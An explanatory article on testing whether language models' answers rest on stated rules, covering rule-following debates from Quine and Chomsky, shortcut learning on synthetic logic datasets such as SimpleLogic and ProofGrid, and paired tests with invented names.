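# Implicit and Explicit Reasoning in Large Neural Models: Testing Whether Answers Rest on Stated Rules

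## What implicit and explicit mean, and what a test has to tell apart

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on text to predict words and that people use to answer questions. Its answer may draw on what it learned in training, on facts and rules supplied in the question, or on both. Researchers often call the learned part implicit and the supplied part explicit. They have built tests to find out which of the two an answer depends on, and whether the model inferred the answer or took a shortcut.

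In an example from *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020), a user asks a model whether a whale has a belly button, and the model wrongly answers no. When the user adds that a mammal has a belly button, the model answers yes. The added sentence does not mention whales, so if the model reasoned its way to the new answer, it must have supplied "a whale is a mammal" itself. Talmor and colleagues, who had trained the model on some thirty thousand generated examples, interpret their results this way.

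Alternatively, the words "has a belly button" in the prompt may have been enough to push the model towards yes, in which case it would have said yes about a trout too. We can't tell from one right answer which explanation is correct.

### Basic terms

The model in the example is RoBERTa, released in 2019. Like its successors, it began with pre-training, a long phase in which a network processes a very large body of text and predicts words that are missing or come next. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to make the right words more probable. Nobody enters facts into the weights one by one. A model has the knowledge that whales are mammals if its weights after training make it treat that statement as true. Many papers call this parametric knowledge. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter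 round of training on one kind of task, such as judging statements true or false.

When a model processes a prompt, the text a user gives it, it turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. The intermediate lists are called hidden states. The model computes new hidden states for each prompt, while its weights stay the same.

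Talmor and colleagues define a fact as a statement that describes a property of a particular entity (John Lennon was a member of the Beatles) and a rule as one that describes a property of a class (mammals have belly buttons). By that definition "a whale is a mammal" is also a rule, since it covers every whale, though most people would call it a fact. The label matters little, because either kind becomes a stated premise when it appears in the text the model reads.

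Premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, "every mammal has a belly button" and "a whale is a mammal" together entail that a whale has a belly button. The premises don't have to be true. "No mammal has a belly button" and "a whale is a mammal" entail that a whale has none, and a model that draws this conclusion has reasoned correctly even though the conclusion is false. Everyday rules are looser because they allow exceptions, so people accept "birds fly" even though penguins don't. Items that test for entailment usually avoid this problem by using rules that hold for every member of the class.

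### Two distinctions under one pair of words

In the whale example, "implicit" describes where a premise is. The rule about mammals is in the prompt, and the classification of whales is in the weights. Much of the more recent literature instead uses "implicit" to mean that the model doesn't write down its intermediate steps.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey, define the terms in this second way. They treat reasoning as a process in two stages. A model π takes an input x and produces a trace, meaning a series of intermediate steps, and then produces an answer a that may depend on both the input and the trace. In explicit reasoning the trace consists of sentences y₁ to yₙ:

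y₁…yₙ ~ π(· | x), then a ~ π(· | x, y₁…yₙ)

The sign ~ reads "sampled from" and the upright bar reads "given". In implicit reasoning a series of internal states h₁ to hₘ takes the place of the sentences, and only the answer comes out:

h₁…hₘ ~ π(· | x), then a ~ π(· | x, h₁…hₘ)

Li and colleagues add that written steps take time and computation and tend to commit the model to one line of thought, whereas hidden states can carry several alternatives at once. They also note that readers can check written steps directly, while hidden steps require indirect methods, such as training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an intermediate result from the hidden states.

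A model can satisfy either formula without reasoning in the way that formula is meant to describe. Every network of this type computes internal states on its way to an answer, so a model that retrieved a memorised answer would satisfy the second formula just as well as a model that inferred it. Li and colleagues rule out retrieval only in the wording beside the formula, which says that the model "performs multi-step inference internally", and a test has to establish whether it does. The first formula places the written steps before the answer and allows the answer to depend on them, but a model that would give the same answer whatever the steps contained still satisfies it.

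The two usages conflict in practice. Talmor and colleagues ran a condition named "explicit reasoning", in which the prompt contained both the rule about mammals and the classification of whales. Their model wrote no steps and returned only one probability for true and one for false. By the survey's definition, any inference it made in this condition was implicit. It is clearer to describe premises as in the prompt or in the weights, and reasoning as written or unwritten. Written reasoning is also called chain of thought.

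| | Written reasoning | Unwritten reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Premises in the prompt** | "Every mammal has a belly button. A whale is a mammal. Does a whale have a belly button? Show your steps." | "Every mammal has a belly button. A whale is a mammal. Does a whale have a belly button? Answer only yes or no." |
| **Premises in the weights** | "Does a whale have a belly button? Show your steps." | "Does a whale have a belly button? Answer only yes or no." |

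The original whale example belongs in the right-hand column but falls between the two rows, because it has one premise in each place. Mixed cases like it are common, because hardly any question includes everything needed to answer it.

The two distinctions are not fully independent. Suppose a model answering the lower left question first writes "a whale is a mammal", a fact it learned in training and stores in its weights. The sentence is then part of the text the model processes, and the next step can use it like a premise from the user. Good performance in the lower left cell and poor performance in the lower right would therefore suggest that the model has the necessary facts but has trouble combining them without writing them down.

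Some commercial systems generate written reasoning steps but withhold them from the user. Li and colleagues appear to distinguish implicit from explicit reasoning by whether the user can see the trace, which would make these systems implicit. For testing, it makes more sense to count the hidden steps as written reasoning, since the model still processes them before answering.

### Four ways to arrive at a right answer

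A test item can state every rule and fact needed to answer it, as in "Every mammal has a belly button. No fish has a belly button. A whale is a mammal. Does a whale have a belly button?" The right answer is yes, and a model could produce it in at least four ways.

The model might recall the answer from a sentence about whale navels in its training text, without using the premises.

The model might instead judge by plausibility, even if it was never trained on text about whale navels. Whales are warm-blooded and bear live young, and the training text tends to associate such animals with belly buttons, so "yes" is the likelier answer. As with recall, the model doesn't use the premises, but its answer comes from a general impression rather than a stored sentence.

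A model might use a shortcut, a feature of the item that predicts the right answer without the inference the item is meant to require. For example, if the program that generated the items always put the relevant rule first, a model could ignore the animals and copy the verdict of the opening sentence, answering yes for "every" and no for "no". Talmor and colleagues prevented this by shuffling their statements into random order. They also made true and false cases equally common, which rules out the simpler shortcut of always giving the more frequent answer.

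Or it might apply the rule by identifying the whale's class, finding the rule for that class and concluding that the whale has the property.

All four give the same output on the original item. Their outputs differ when the item is changed, though not every change distinguishes all four. In the table below, "okapi" means an okapi, a mammal few texts discuss, replaces the whale. "Invented names" means made-up words replace whale, mammal and fish. "Changed premise" means the third sentence reads "A whale is a fish". "Swapped rules" means the item opens with "No mammal has a belly button. Every fish has a belly button."

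| Source of the answer | Okapi (right answer: yes) | Invented names (yes) | Changed premise (no) | Swapped rules (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A guess, unless the training text covered it | A guess | Yes, wrong | Yes, wrong |
| Plausibility | Yes | A guess | Yes, wrong | Yes, wrong |
| Shortcut (copy the first sentence) | Yes | Yes | Yes, wrong | No |
| Rule application | Yes | Yes | No | No |

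Changing the premise is the only one of the four changes that separates rule application from all three alternatives. Invented names exclude recall and plausibility but not the shortcut, which doesn't depend on the names. Swapping the rules doesn't exclude the shortcut either. Even with the changed premise, a model could pass by using a different shortcut, such as answering no whenever the whale and the word "fish" appear in the same sentence, though that shortcut would fail elsewhere. An experimenter can exclude only the shortcuts that someone has thought of or that the design happens to block.

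The predictions also assume that a model uses only one process at a time. A model might apply rules competently, but a strong prior belief could still override the result when the conclusion is absurd. It would then fail the last two columns for reasons that have little to do with its ability to infer. A model that guesses may also favor one answer. If it favors yes, it will score well on any set of items where yes is usually right.

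Deleting a premise gives a result that is harder to interpret than changing one. If the experimenter removes "a whale is a mammal" and the model still answers yes, recall or plausibility could explain the result, but so could rule application with the missing premise drawn from the weights. Asking the question with no premises gives a rough measure of how much recall and plausibility could explain. RoBERTa got 65.2 per cent of such bare statements right, where guessing would have given 50.

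### Fitting a rule and following it

Suppose a model gives the right answer in every column for thousands of items. Its answers agree with the rule, but the rule may have played no part in producing them. Philosophers and psychologists argued about whether rules produce people's answers long before anyone asked the same about language models.

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by one. He imagined two different grammars of English that pick out exactly the same sentences as well formed, which he called extensionally equivalent. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, behavior fits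 a rule if the rule describes it truly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behavior only if it helps cause it and the person knows the rule and can state it.

Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. Following a rule in this way falls between fitting and guiding, and Quine asked what evidence could show that speakers do it. If two grammars allow the same sentences, no number of acceptable sentences will show which grammar is in a speaker's head. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Quine argued that asking speakers which division is real is circular, because the question has no clear meaning until someone says what would count as an answer. He did not rule out this middle condition, but he asked that it "link up somehow"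 with observable dispositions, such as a readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences and not others.

Scholars still dispute whether Chomsky met the challenge. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a consensus that he did but argues that it is mistaken.

A language model that correctly answers questions about whales and mammals is in Chomsky's middle position. Its answers may fit the rule "if A is a B and every B has P, then A has P", though nobody has found that sentence in its weights. Extensional equivalence arises here too. One network might start from the whale, move up to mammal and then look for properties of mammals. Another might start from belly buttons, collect the classes that have them and check whether whales belong to one. Their answers would agree on every item, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell the networks apart.

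Quine's strict condition doesn't work well for these systems, because a model can state a rule fluently whether or not its answers depend on it. His remark about cause and effect still applies, and it is easier to test here. An experimenter can quickly rewrite a rule in a prompt and ask again, whereas nobody could replace a Danish boy's old grammar with the new one to see how his speech changed.

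### What would count as evidence of a rule

Psychologists took up the question experimentally. In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether a person uses an abstract rule. They concluded that people do use several, including modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q") and the law of large numbers. They were responding to theories that gave abstract rules little or no part in reasoning, and held that people instead compare new cases with remembered ones or reason using connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's models.

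Six years later, Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, reviewed much of this kind of evidence and found most of it weaker than it looked. They first distinguished following a rule from merely behaving as a rule describes. A motorist who stops at a red light follows a rule, because a representation of the rule affects the behaviour. Planets move as Newton's laws describe, but they have no representation of those laws. On their account, applying a rule means strictly matching a new case against a stored condition that is more abstract than the case, such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". Using similarity means partially matching the new case against stored cases that are just as specific, as when an animal is judged to be a dog because it resembles the last dog more than it resembles anything else. The same knowledge can be used in both ways. "Monkeys like bananas" works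 as a rule when the next animal is a monkey, and as a basis for analogy when it is a gorilla.

One criterion for rule use is that performance should be no worse on new items than on familiar ones, because a rule contains no record of which cases have come up before. A sharper version uses cases that fall under one rule but resemble members of another class, such as the whale, a mammal that looks like a fish. Hahn and Chater consider this tool effective, but better at refuting an account than at supporting one. If an experiment finds no effect of resemblance, that is evidence against the view that people compare new cases with remembered ones, at least in the form the experimenter assumes they stored them. It does not establish that people use a rule, because other mechanisms remain possible.

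Smith and colleagues also suggested priming as a criterion. If solving one problem speeds up the next, and the two share a rule but no surface content, the rule would seem to be what carried over. Hahn and Chater reply that people may store particular cases in an abstract form, tagged for example as "permission" or "obligation", and that similarity between the tags would produce the same speed-up. A third criterion is that difficulty should grow with the number of rules a problem requires. Hahn and Chater argue that this helps to test a specific theory that names its rules, but that the general claim that people use rules makes no prediction about difficulty until somebody specifies the rules and how the mind applies them. People's own reports of the rules they used count as evidence where they agree with other measurements, but in some experiments people demonstrably had not followed the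 rules they reported.

Even a change of vocabulary does not settle whether people are using rules. In experiments on artificial grammars, people memorise strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules, then judge whether new strings obey the same rules. They do better than chance even when the new strings use entirely different letters, though the margin is then usually small. This could reflect knowledge of rules that don't depend on particular letters, but Hahn and Chater point to models that match or exceed human performance without any rules, by comparing the pattern of a new string with the patterns of remembered ones. Testing a language model with invented names leaves the same doubt, because the model could succeed by analogy with worked examples of the same form.

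Hahn and Chater considered the connectionist networks of their day neither rule-based nor similarity-based, because activity flows through the weights without the input being matched against a stored rule or a stored case. On this view, any rules an analyst extracts from such a network only describe its behaviour. This remains a serious position on knowledge in a language model's weights. It is harder to maintain when the rule is in the prompt, because the network then represents the rule in the hidden states for those words, and an experimenter can check whether that representation affects the answer.

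They recommended several tests, including one that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. Suppose people learn that an object belongs to a category if it is not red or is a triangle, and some later misremember this as "not red and a triangle". They should then make mistakes on every object for which the two rules give different answers. People who rely on remembered examples should instead make scattered mistakes, on objects similar to the examples they have forgotten, although someone who remembered only a single typical example might also make widespread mistakes. An experimenter studying people has to wait for someone to misremember the rule in the right way, but one studying a language model can change "or" to "and" in the prompt and see which answers change.

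## Testing with every fact and rule in the prompt, and removing statistical shortcuts

Changing one word of a rule is informative only if the experimenter knows which answers should change. This is clearest when the prompt contains every fact and rule the answer depends on, so that the model needs nothing it learned in training. A program can write hundreds of thousands of such prompts and work out the right answer to each. But large sets of these prompts contain statistical regularities, and a model can learn those instead of the logic.

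### Facts, rules and rounds

A self-contained item has facts, if-then rules and a query, which is the statement the model must judge. Here is a small one:

- Facts: Alice is tender. Alice is lonely.
- Rules: If lonely, then tame. If tame, then friendly. If friendly and homely, then dull. If tender, then homely. If dull and proud, then messy.
- Query: Alice is dull?

A standard way to solve it is forward chaining, which starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions are all known, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

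| Round | Rules that newly apply | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If lonely, then tame. If tender, then homely. | tame, homely |
| 2 | If tame, then friendly. | friendly |
| 3 | If friendly and homely, then dull. | dull |
| 4 | None | None |

So the answer is true. A conclusion's proof depth is the number of the round in which it first appears, so "dull" has depth 3, "homely" has depth 1, and a fact has depth 0. The order of the rules in the text makes no difference.

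If the query is "Alice is messy?", the answer is false, because nothing in the item establishes that she is proud. "False" here means only that the statement doesn't follow from the facts and rules, which don't establish its opposite either.

A query without a proof has no obvious depth, so researchers have to choose a convention. A solver that works backwards from "messy" finds after one step that nothing can establish "proud", which suggests a depth of 1. A solver that works forwards runs out of new conclusions after three rounds, which suggests a depth of 3. The choice affects which shortcuts a model can use.

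Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson started a line of research on such items in 2020 with the RuleTaker dataset. A program filled in templates to produce sentences like "If someone is young and round then they are kind". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) puts the dataset's size at about 500,000 items and its maximum depth at 5. The rules allow a limited form of negation, and the model answers only true or false.

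Networks fine-tuned on RuleTaker answered nearly every question correctly and also handled proofs deeper than any in their training data. Clark and colleagues called them "soft reasoners". However, test items generated by the same program as the training items share their regularities, so a high score on them is weak evidence of reasoning.

### One logic, two ways of drawing problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, examined the question using SimpleLogic, a set of problems small enough to define completely. Each problem uses 5 to 30 predicates, which are adjectives such as "happy" or "complicated" from a fixed list of 150. It has at least one fact and at most four times as many rules as predicates. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and depth ranges from 0 to 6. Every sentence follows the same template, and a program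 combines the adjectives at random, so knowing what they mean doesn't help. Other researchers remove meaning more thoroughly by inventing the words. In one published problem, there are three facts about Alice and more than sixty rules, and the task is to decide whether she is dull. The rules show that she is, by way of "lonely", "tame" and "friendly", and most of the other rules are irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues worked with BERT, the Google model on which RoBERTa is based. They first proved that, with the right weights, a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes n − 2 rounds or fewer.

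The proof works by constructing the weights. The first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true. Each later layer then performs one round of forward chaining. For each condition, it compares the predicate with every fact and every rule's conclusion in the problem. If it finds a match that already counts as true, the condition gets a value between 0.8 and 1, and otherwise a value between 0 and 0.2. The layer adds the three values to get a sum s and assigns the rule's conclusion the value

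10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

When all three conditions are established, the sum is at least 2.4 and the formula returns 1. If one is missing, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula returns 0. With these weights, the standard twelve-layer BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. Any failure of a trained BERT at depth 6 must therefore come from what it learned, since the network can represent the correct procedure.

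If training problems were drawn uniformly from the whole space, over 99.99 per cent would have 30 predicates and 120 rules, because large problems far outnumber small ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods. Rule-Priority picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, fills in the rest at random, and runs forward chaining to find out whether the query is true. Label-Priority first assigns true or false to each predicate, then draws facts and rules consistent with those values. Both methods can produce any problem in the space, and the same procedure solves all of them.

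They drew 80,000 problems per depth with each method and trained one BERT on each set and a third on a mixture of the two. For the mixture, they also made a variant of Label-Priority in which a conclusion tends to have more alternative proofs. The table shows percent accuracy at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
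| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-Priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

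At depth 6, the model trained on Rule-Priority problems scores 95.5 per cent on problems of that kind but only 57.3 per cent on the other kind, not much better than guessing. Training on both kinds doesn't fix this, since a slight change to one of the problem generators makes the model fail again.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but some of their results support this better than others. The model trained on Rule-Priority still gets 96 per cent of Label-Priority problems right at depth 3, and a network that had learned a few rounds of forward chaining and guessed when a problem needed more would produce much the same results. The model trained on Label-Priority is stronger evidence for their conclusion. It gets only 66.9 per cent of Rule-Priority problems right at depth 1, drops to 53 per cent at depth 2, and then improves as the problems get deeper. A procedure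 that ran out of steps would keep getting worse.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can create new conclusions but can never remove an old one, a property logicians call the monotonicity of entailment. So with the facts and predicates held fixed, a randomly chosen query is more likely to have a proof when there are more rules. In Rule-Priority problems, 49.9 per cent of queries are true when there are 38 rules, and 92.7 per cent are true when there are 80. A model could therefore beat chance by counting rules and answering "true" whenever there are more than 40.

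This shortcut comes from the logic itself, so an experimenter can't remove it by shuffling, as they could if the relevant rule always came first. Zhang and colleagues also found it in Label-Priority problems and in uniform draws, though its strength differed in each. A model that relies on it will therefore make mistakes when the generator changes. Other features of a problem also correlate with its answer. More facts make a true answer more likely, while longer rules make it less likely, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than one with a single condition.

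To find out whether BERT used the rule count, they built a Rule-Priority set in which true and false answers were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 88.3 per cent on this set at depth 6, down from 95.5. They argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop. That may be slightly too strong, because the balanced set has a larger share of problems with many rules and no proof, and these could be harder for other reasons. The training result is more convincing. A BERT trained on the balanced set reached 68.1 per cent on Label-Priority problems at depth 6, up from 57.3, so removing this one feature helped but left most of the failure in place.

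Removing many features at once soon becomes impractical. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature are true, and p is more than half. To balance them, the experimenter discards true problems until both answers are equally common, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the original number. Ending up with as many problems as before therefore means generating

1 / [2(1 − p)]

times as many to begin with. Among Rule-Priority problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8 per cent are true, so the experimenter needs about 5.5 times the data. If the average statement also contains between 2.65 and 2.75 predicates, the share rises to 97.5 per cent and the factor to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1 per cent and the factor nearly 56. That is the price of balancing one combination of three features, and other combinations can be more lopsided. Even balancing the rule count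 alone up to 110 would have meant generating roughly 56 million problems. Besides, a network can pick up on combinations of features that nobody would think to balance.

### Training against the shortcuts

Four years later, Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same two generators and reached a more hopeful result. They tried to make misleading features less useful than the logic, rather than remove every one.

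The experiments used small networks trained from scratch on Rule-Priority problems only, with up to 30 predicates and depths up to 6. The basic network had 8 layers and about 2.2 million weights. Its input was numbered symbols instead of English, and each symbol had a tag marking it as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or a query. The experiments therefore tested deduction without the difficulty of reading ordinary sentences.

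Earlier researchers had balanced unprovable problems by depth, which they measured by working backwards from the query. Vompa and Tammet found that most of those problems were still shallow when a solver worked forwards, so a network could use a problem's complexity as a clue to its answer. Their first step was to balance the unprovable problems by the number of forward rounds instead.

They then added a nearly identical problem with the opposite answer for each training problem. In the Alice item, replacing "If friendly and homely, then dull" with "If friendly and proud, then dull" would create such a partner. This change breaks the proof but keeps the number of rules and the number of times "dull" appears the same. Their program makes such changes automatically. It breaks a proof by removing rules or facts, usually adding harmless replacements, and creates one by adding the missing rule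 and removing another with the same conclusion.

Across the original Rule-Priority problems, the correlation between the number of rules and a true answer was 0.277. Among the partners it was −0.247, and in the combined set it was 0.019. Other features kept more of their correlation with the answer. For example, the correlation for the number of rules that conclude the query fell from 0.486 in the original problems to 0.131 in the combined set. Vompa and Tammet also note that a network might still exploit these statistics by learning to tell originals from partners and applying the opposite statistics to each.

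Another change was to attention, the mechanism by which a layer lets one word's hidden state draw on those of other words. In many language models, a word can draw only on earlier words, so a rule's hidden states can't reflect a fact that comes after it. Vompa and Tammet's model lets every part of the problem draw on every other part. BERT already does this, so the change can't be a sufficient fix by itself.

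Finally, they trained each network to answer in two ways, once directly and once after writing out the steps of forward chaining. Neither output could draw on the other, so the direct answer couldn't copy the result of the steps. The two shared only the network's weights and its processing of the problem. They hoped that learning to write the steps would change those weights in a way that also improved the direct answer.

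Averaged over combinations of the other ingredients, joint training raised unwritten accuracy on Label-Priority problems by 18.9 percentage points, and full visibility raised it by 8.4. The paired problems added 7.1 points when combined with joint training. Without joint training, they didn't help on these problems and lowered accuracy on Rule-Priority problems by 27.5 points. The plain network scored 87.9 per cent on Rule-Priority problems, but the same network trained with only the pairs added scored 55.7 per cent. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that relies entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once they are removed. If so, much of the plain network's accuracy came from shortcuts, although the paired problems may also be harder to learn from.

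With all three ingredients, the 8-layer network reached 85.7 per cent on Label-Priority problems. The BERT of Zhang and colleagues averaged 88 per cent on such problems over the seven depths, but the two figures are not comparable, because Vompa and Tammet define the depth of unprovable problems differently and use a far smaller network. Their own networks can be compared with each other, and among them the number of layers matters most. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on Label-Priority problems with up to 30 predicates. No network was trained on problems from the Label-Priority generator or on problems of depth greater than 6.

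| Layers | Depth 0–6, unwritten | Depth 0–6, written | Depth 7–12, unwritten | Depth 7–12, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

At the problem depths used in training, unwritten reasoning catches up with written reasoning. On Label-Priority problems, it needs 48 layers to come within one point at every depth and stay there. Neither widening the network nor adding layers without joint training had this effect. A 32-layer network trained only on direct answers scored 61.6 per cent, below the 65.6 per cent of its 8-layer counterpart.

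Written reasoning still does better on these problems when they are deeper than those in training, but it makes errors when they are also much larger. On deeper problems with up to 60 predicates, the 128-layer network got 78 per cent right without writing out its steps and 83 per cent when it wrote them out. On Rule-Priority problems of the same size and depth, it did better without writing, getting 88.9 per cent right compared with 81 per cent.

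Six rounds took 48 layers, which is puzzling because the hand-built BERT needs only about one layer per round. The networks may be combining rules as well as forward chaining. From "if lonely, then tame" and "if tame, then friendly", a network could derive "if lonely, then friendly" before using any facts. Each layer could then join the rules built by the previous one, so that a chain of eight rules takes three layers. This works well when rules have a single condition, but with several conditions the number of combined rules grows quickly. The results partly fit this explanation. A 4-layer network, too shallow for five rounds of forward chaining, got 92 per cent of depth-5 problems right when every rule had one condition, but only 65 per cent when every rule had three. Like Quine's two grammars, the two methods give the same answers wherever both succeed, and both are valid inference. But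 a 2-layer network, which seems too shallow for either method, still got 84 per cent of the one-condition problems right, so some of these scores probably reflect remaining shortcuts. Vompa and Tammet suspect a mixture of methods and don't explain why so many layers are needed. When they decoded the hidden states, they found more of the intermediate conclusions in the deeper networks.

Ordinary language models get no such training. Vompa and Tammet gave the same problems to several open models with about 30 billion weights. When the models had to answer without writing any steps, they did no better than guessing on Label-Priority problems from depth 2 onwards, and they scored below 70 per cent on Rule-Priority problems beyond depth 2. Qwen 3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored above 90 per cent on both kinds when it could write its steps, so it could evidently apply the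 rules, but mostly only in writing. The slightly better scores on Rule-Priority problems without written steps may not reflect inference at all, because a query that appears often in those problems is more likely to be true, which is hardly the case in Label-Priority problems.

### Asking for a proof

A model that answers only true or false can be right half the time by guessing. Arkoudas and Batzoglou require more than a true-or-false answer in ProofGrid, a suite of 15 tasks in which models write, check or repair proofs that a program can verify line by line. Most problems use letters in place of words, so models have little to recall. The models write in a small formal language that the prompt explains in full.

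The easiest writing task has 400 problems. Their logic is richer than SimpleLogic's because it includes "or" and "not" and allows a proof to assume something to refute it. The median length of the shortest correct proof that any model found for each problem was 19 lines. A strict checker rejects any departure from the rules of the language. A lenient one overlooks slips such as omitting a semicolon or naming the rule for the left half of an "and" statement when using the right half, but it still rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow.

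In the easiest checking task, models judge 300 proofs, half of them faulty, and must identify the first error in each faulty one. The table gives percentage scores for six of the 24 models.

| Model | Writing, lenient | Writing, strict | Checking, with first error | Checking, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 84 | 92 | 95 |
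| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 60 | 90 | 94 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 30 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10 | 23 | 51 |

The best models in the study had essentially solved this level by early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the gap between the two writing scores, which averages 19 points, reflects the difference between finding a proof and writing it down correctly. They don't consider the second skill trivial, since a model that misapplies a rule in its prompt has failed to follow a stated rule, even if its conclusion is sound.

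GPT-4o's results show that a correct verdict on a proof can hide a failure to identify the error. It judged 51 per cent of the proofs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, but scored only 23 per cent when it also had to identify the error. Among the strongest models, the difference is only two or three percentage points.

ProofGrid tests reasoning that models write out, so high scores on it don't conflict with the open models' poor results when they answer without written reasoning. The suite also has harder tasks, some of which no model in the study could solve. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that even strong models often put a faulty step in a proof and then reject the same step when given it in isolation.

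### A checklist for shortcut control

These studies suggest several precautions for anyone who writes or uses self-contained items.

- Balance true and false answers at every depth, and report accuracy depth by depth. For queries without a proof, measure depth forwards as well as backwards. An average over all depths can hide a collapse at the deep end.
- Before testing a model, check how well simple counts predict the answers. Useful ones are the number of rules, the number of facts and the number of rules that conclude the query. If a formula based on these counts gets 70 per cent right, then the model has to beat 70, not 50.
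- Include minimal pairs with opposite answers, and give credit only when the model gets both members right. A model that responds to the surface of the item will tend to answer both the same way and score nothing. Check as well that nothing except the logic distinguishes the altered items from the originals.
- Test on problems from a second generator that played no part in training, and preferably on a variant of that one too. A sharp drop reveals that the model relied on something specific to the first generator, though not what it was. A good score excludes only the shortcuts that the generators don't share.
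- Where the format allows, ask for a proof or for the location of an error, and let a program check it.

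## Replacing familiar names with invented ones

A high score on randomly combined adjectives doesn't show how much a model relies on memory when a question is about whales or France. To measure that, an experimenter can write each item twice, once with familiar names and once with invented ones. For example:

- Familiar: Every cat is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous. Fae is a cat. Is Fae herbivorous?
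- Invented: Every wumpus is a yumpus. No yumpus is zorbic. Fae is a wumpus. Is Fae zorbic?

The same two steps lead to "no" in both versions. A model that uses only the text should do equally well on both, apart from any difficulty reading strange words. If it does worse on the invented version, the familiar content was helping it.

Testing whether a model's answers rest on the stated rules requires asking the same questions with familiar names and with invented ones. A low score on the invented version alone might only mean that the inference is hard. If the two versions used unrelated questions, one set might be harder than the other.

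### Working out a paired difference

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A model answers 200 questions, each in one version with familiar names and another with invented names. It gets 168 right in both versions, 16 right only with familiar names, 6 right only with invented names, and 10 wrong in both. Its accuracy is therefore 92 per cent with familiar names and 87 per cent with invented ones.

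Give each question a difference d of −1 if the model loses it when the names change, +1 if it gains it, and 0 otherwise. The mean difference is (6 − 16)/200 = −0.05, or −5 percentage points. The standard deviation of d is √(22/200 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.328, so a 95 per cent confidence interval is

−0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.328/√200 ≈ −0.05 ± 0.045

The interval runs from −9.5 to −0.5 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 200 questions, the interval would have run from about −11 to +1. Pairing the questions narrows the interval because the 178 questions with the same result in both versions add no noise.

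The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same document, one confusing paragraph can cause several errors, and the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives. A common remedy is to bootstrap whole documents. A program draws documents at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, computes the mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives the interval.

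### Earlier versions of the test

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, made an early comparison of this kind with a dataset called PrOntoQA. A program generates a chain of categories and a question that takes one, three or five steps to answer. Some chains are fictional and use words like "wumpus", some are true, and some use real words but make false statements such as "All mammals are cats". Only the strongest OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. It did much better on true chains than on fictional ones, and going from three steps to five didn't lower its accuracy on the true chains. Saparov and He think it used background knowledge to skip steps. However, the true chains came from three hand-written hierarchies, while the program generated the others at random, so the conditions differed in more than their names.

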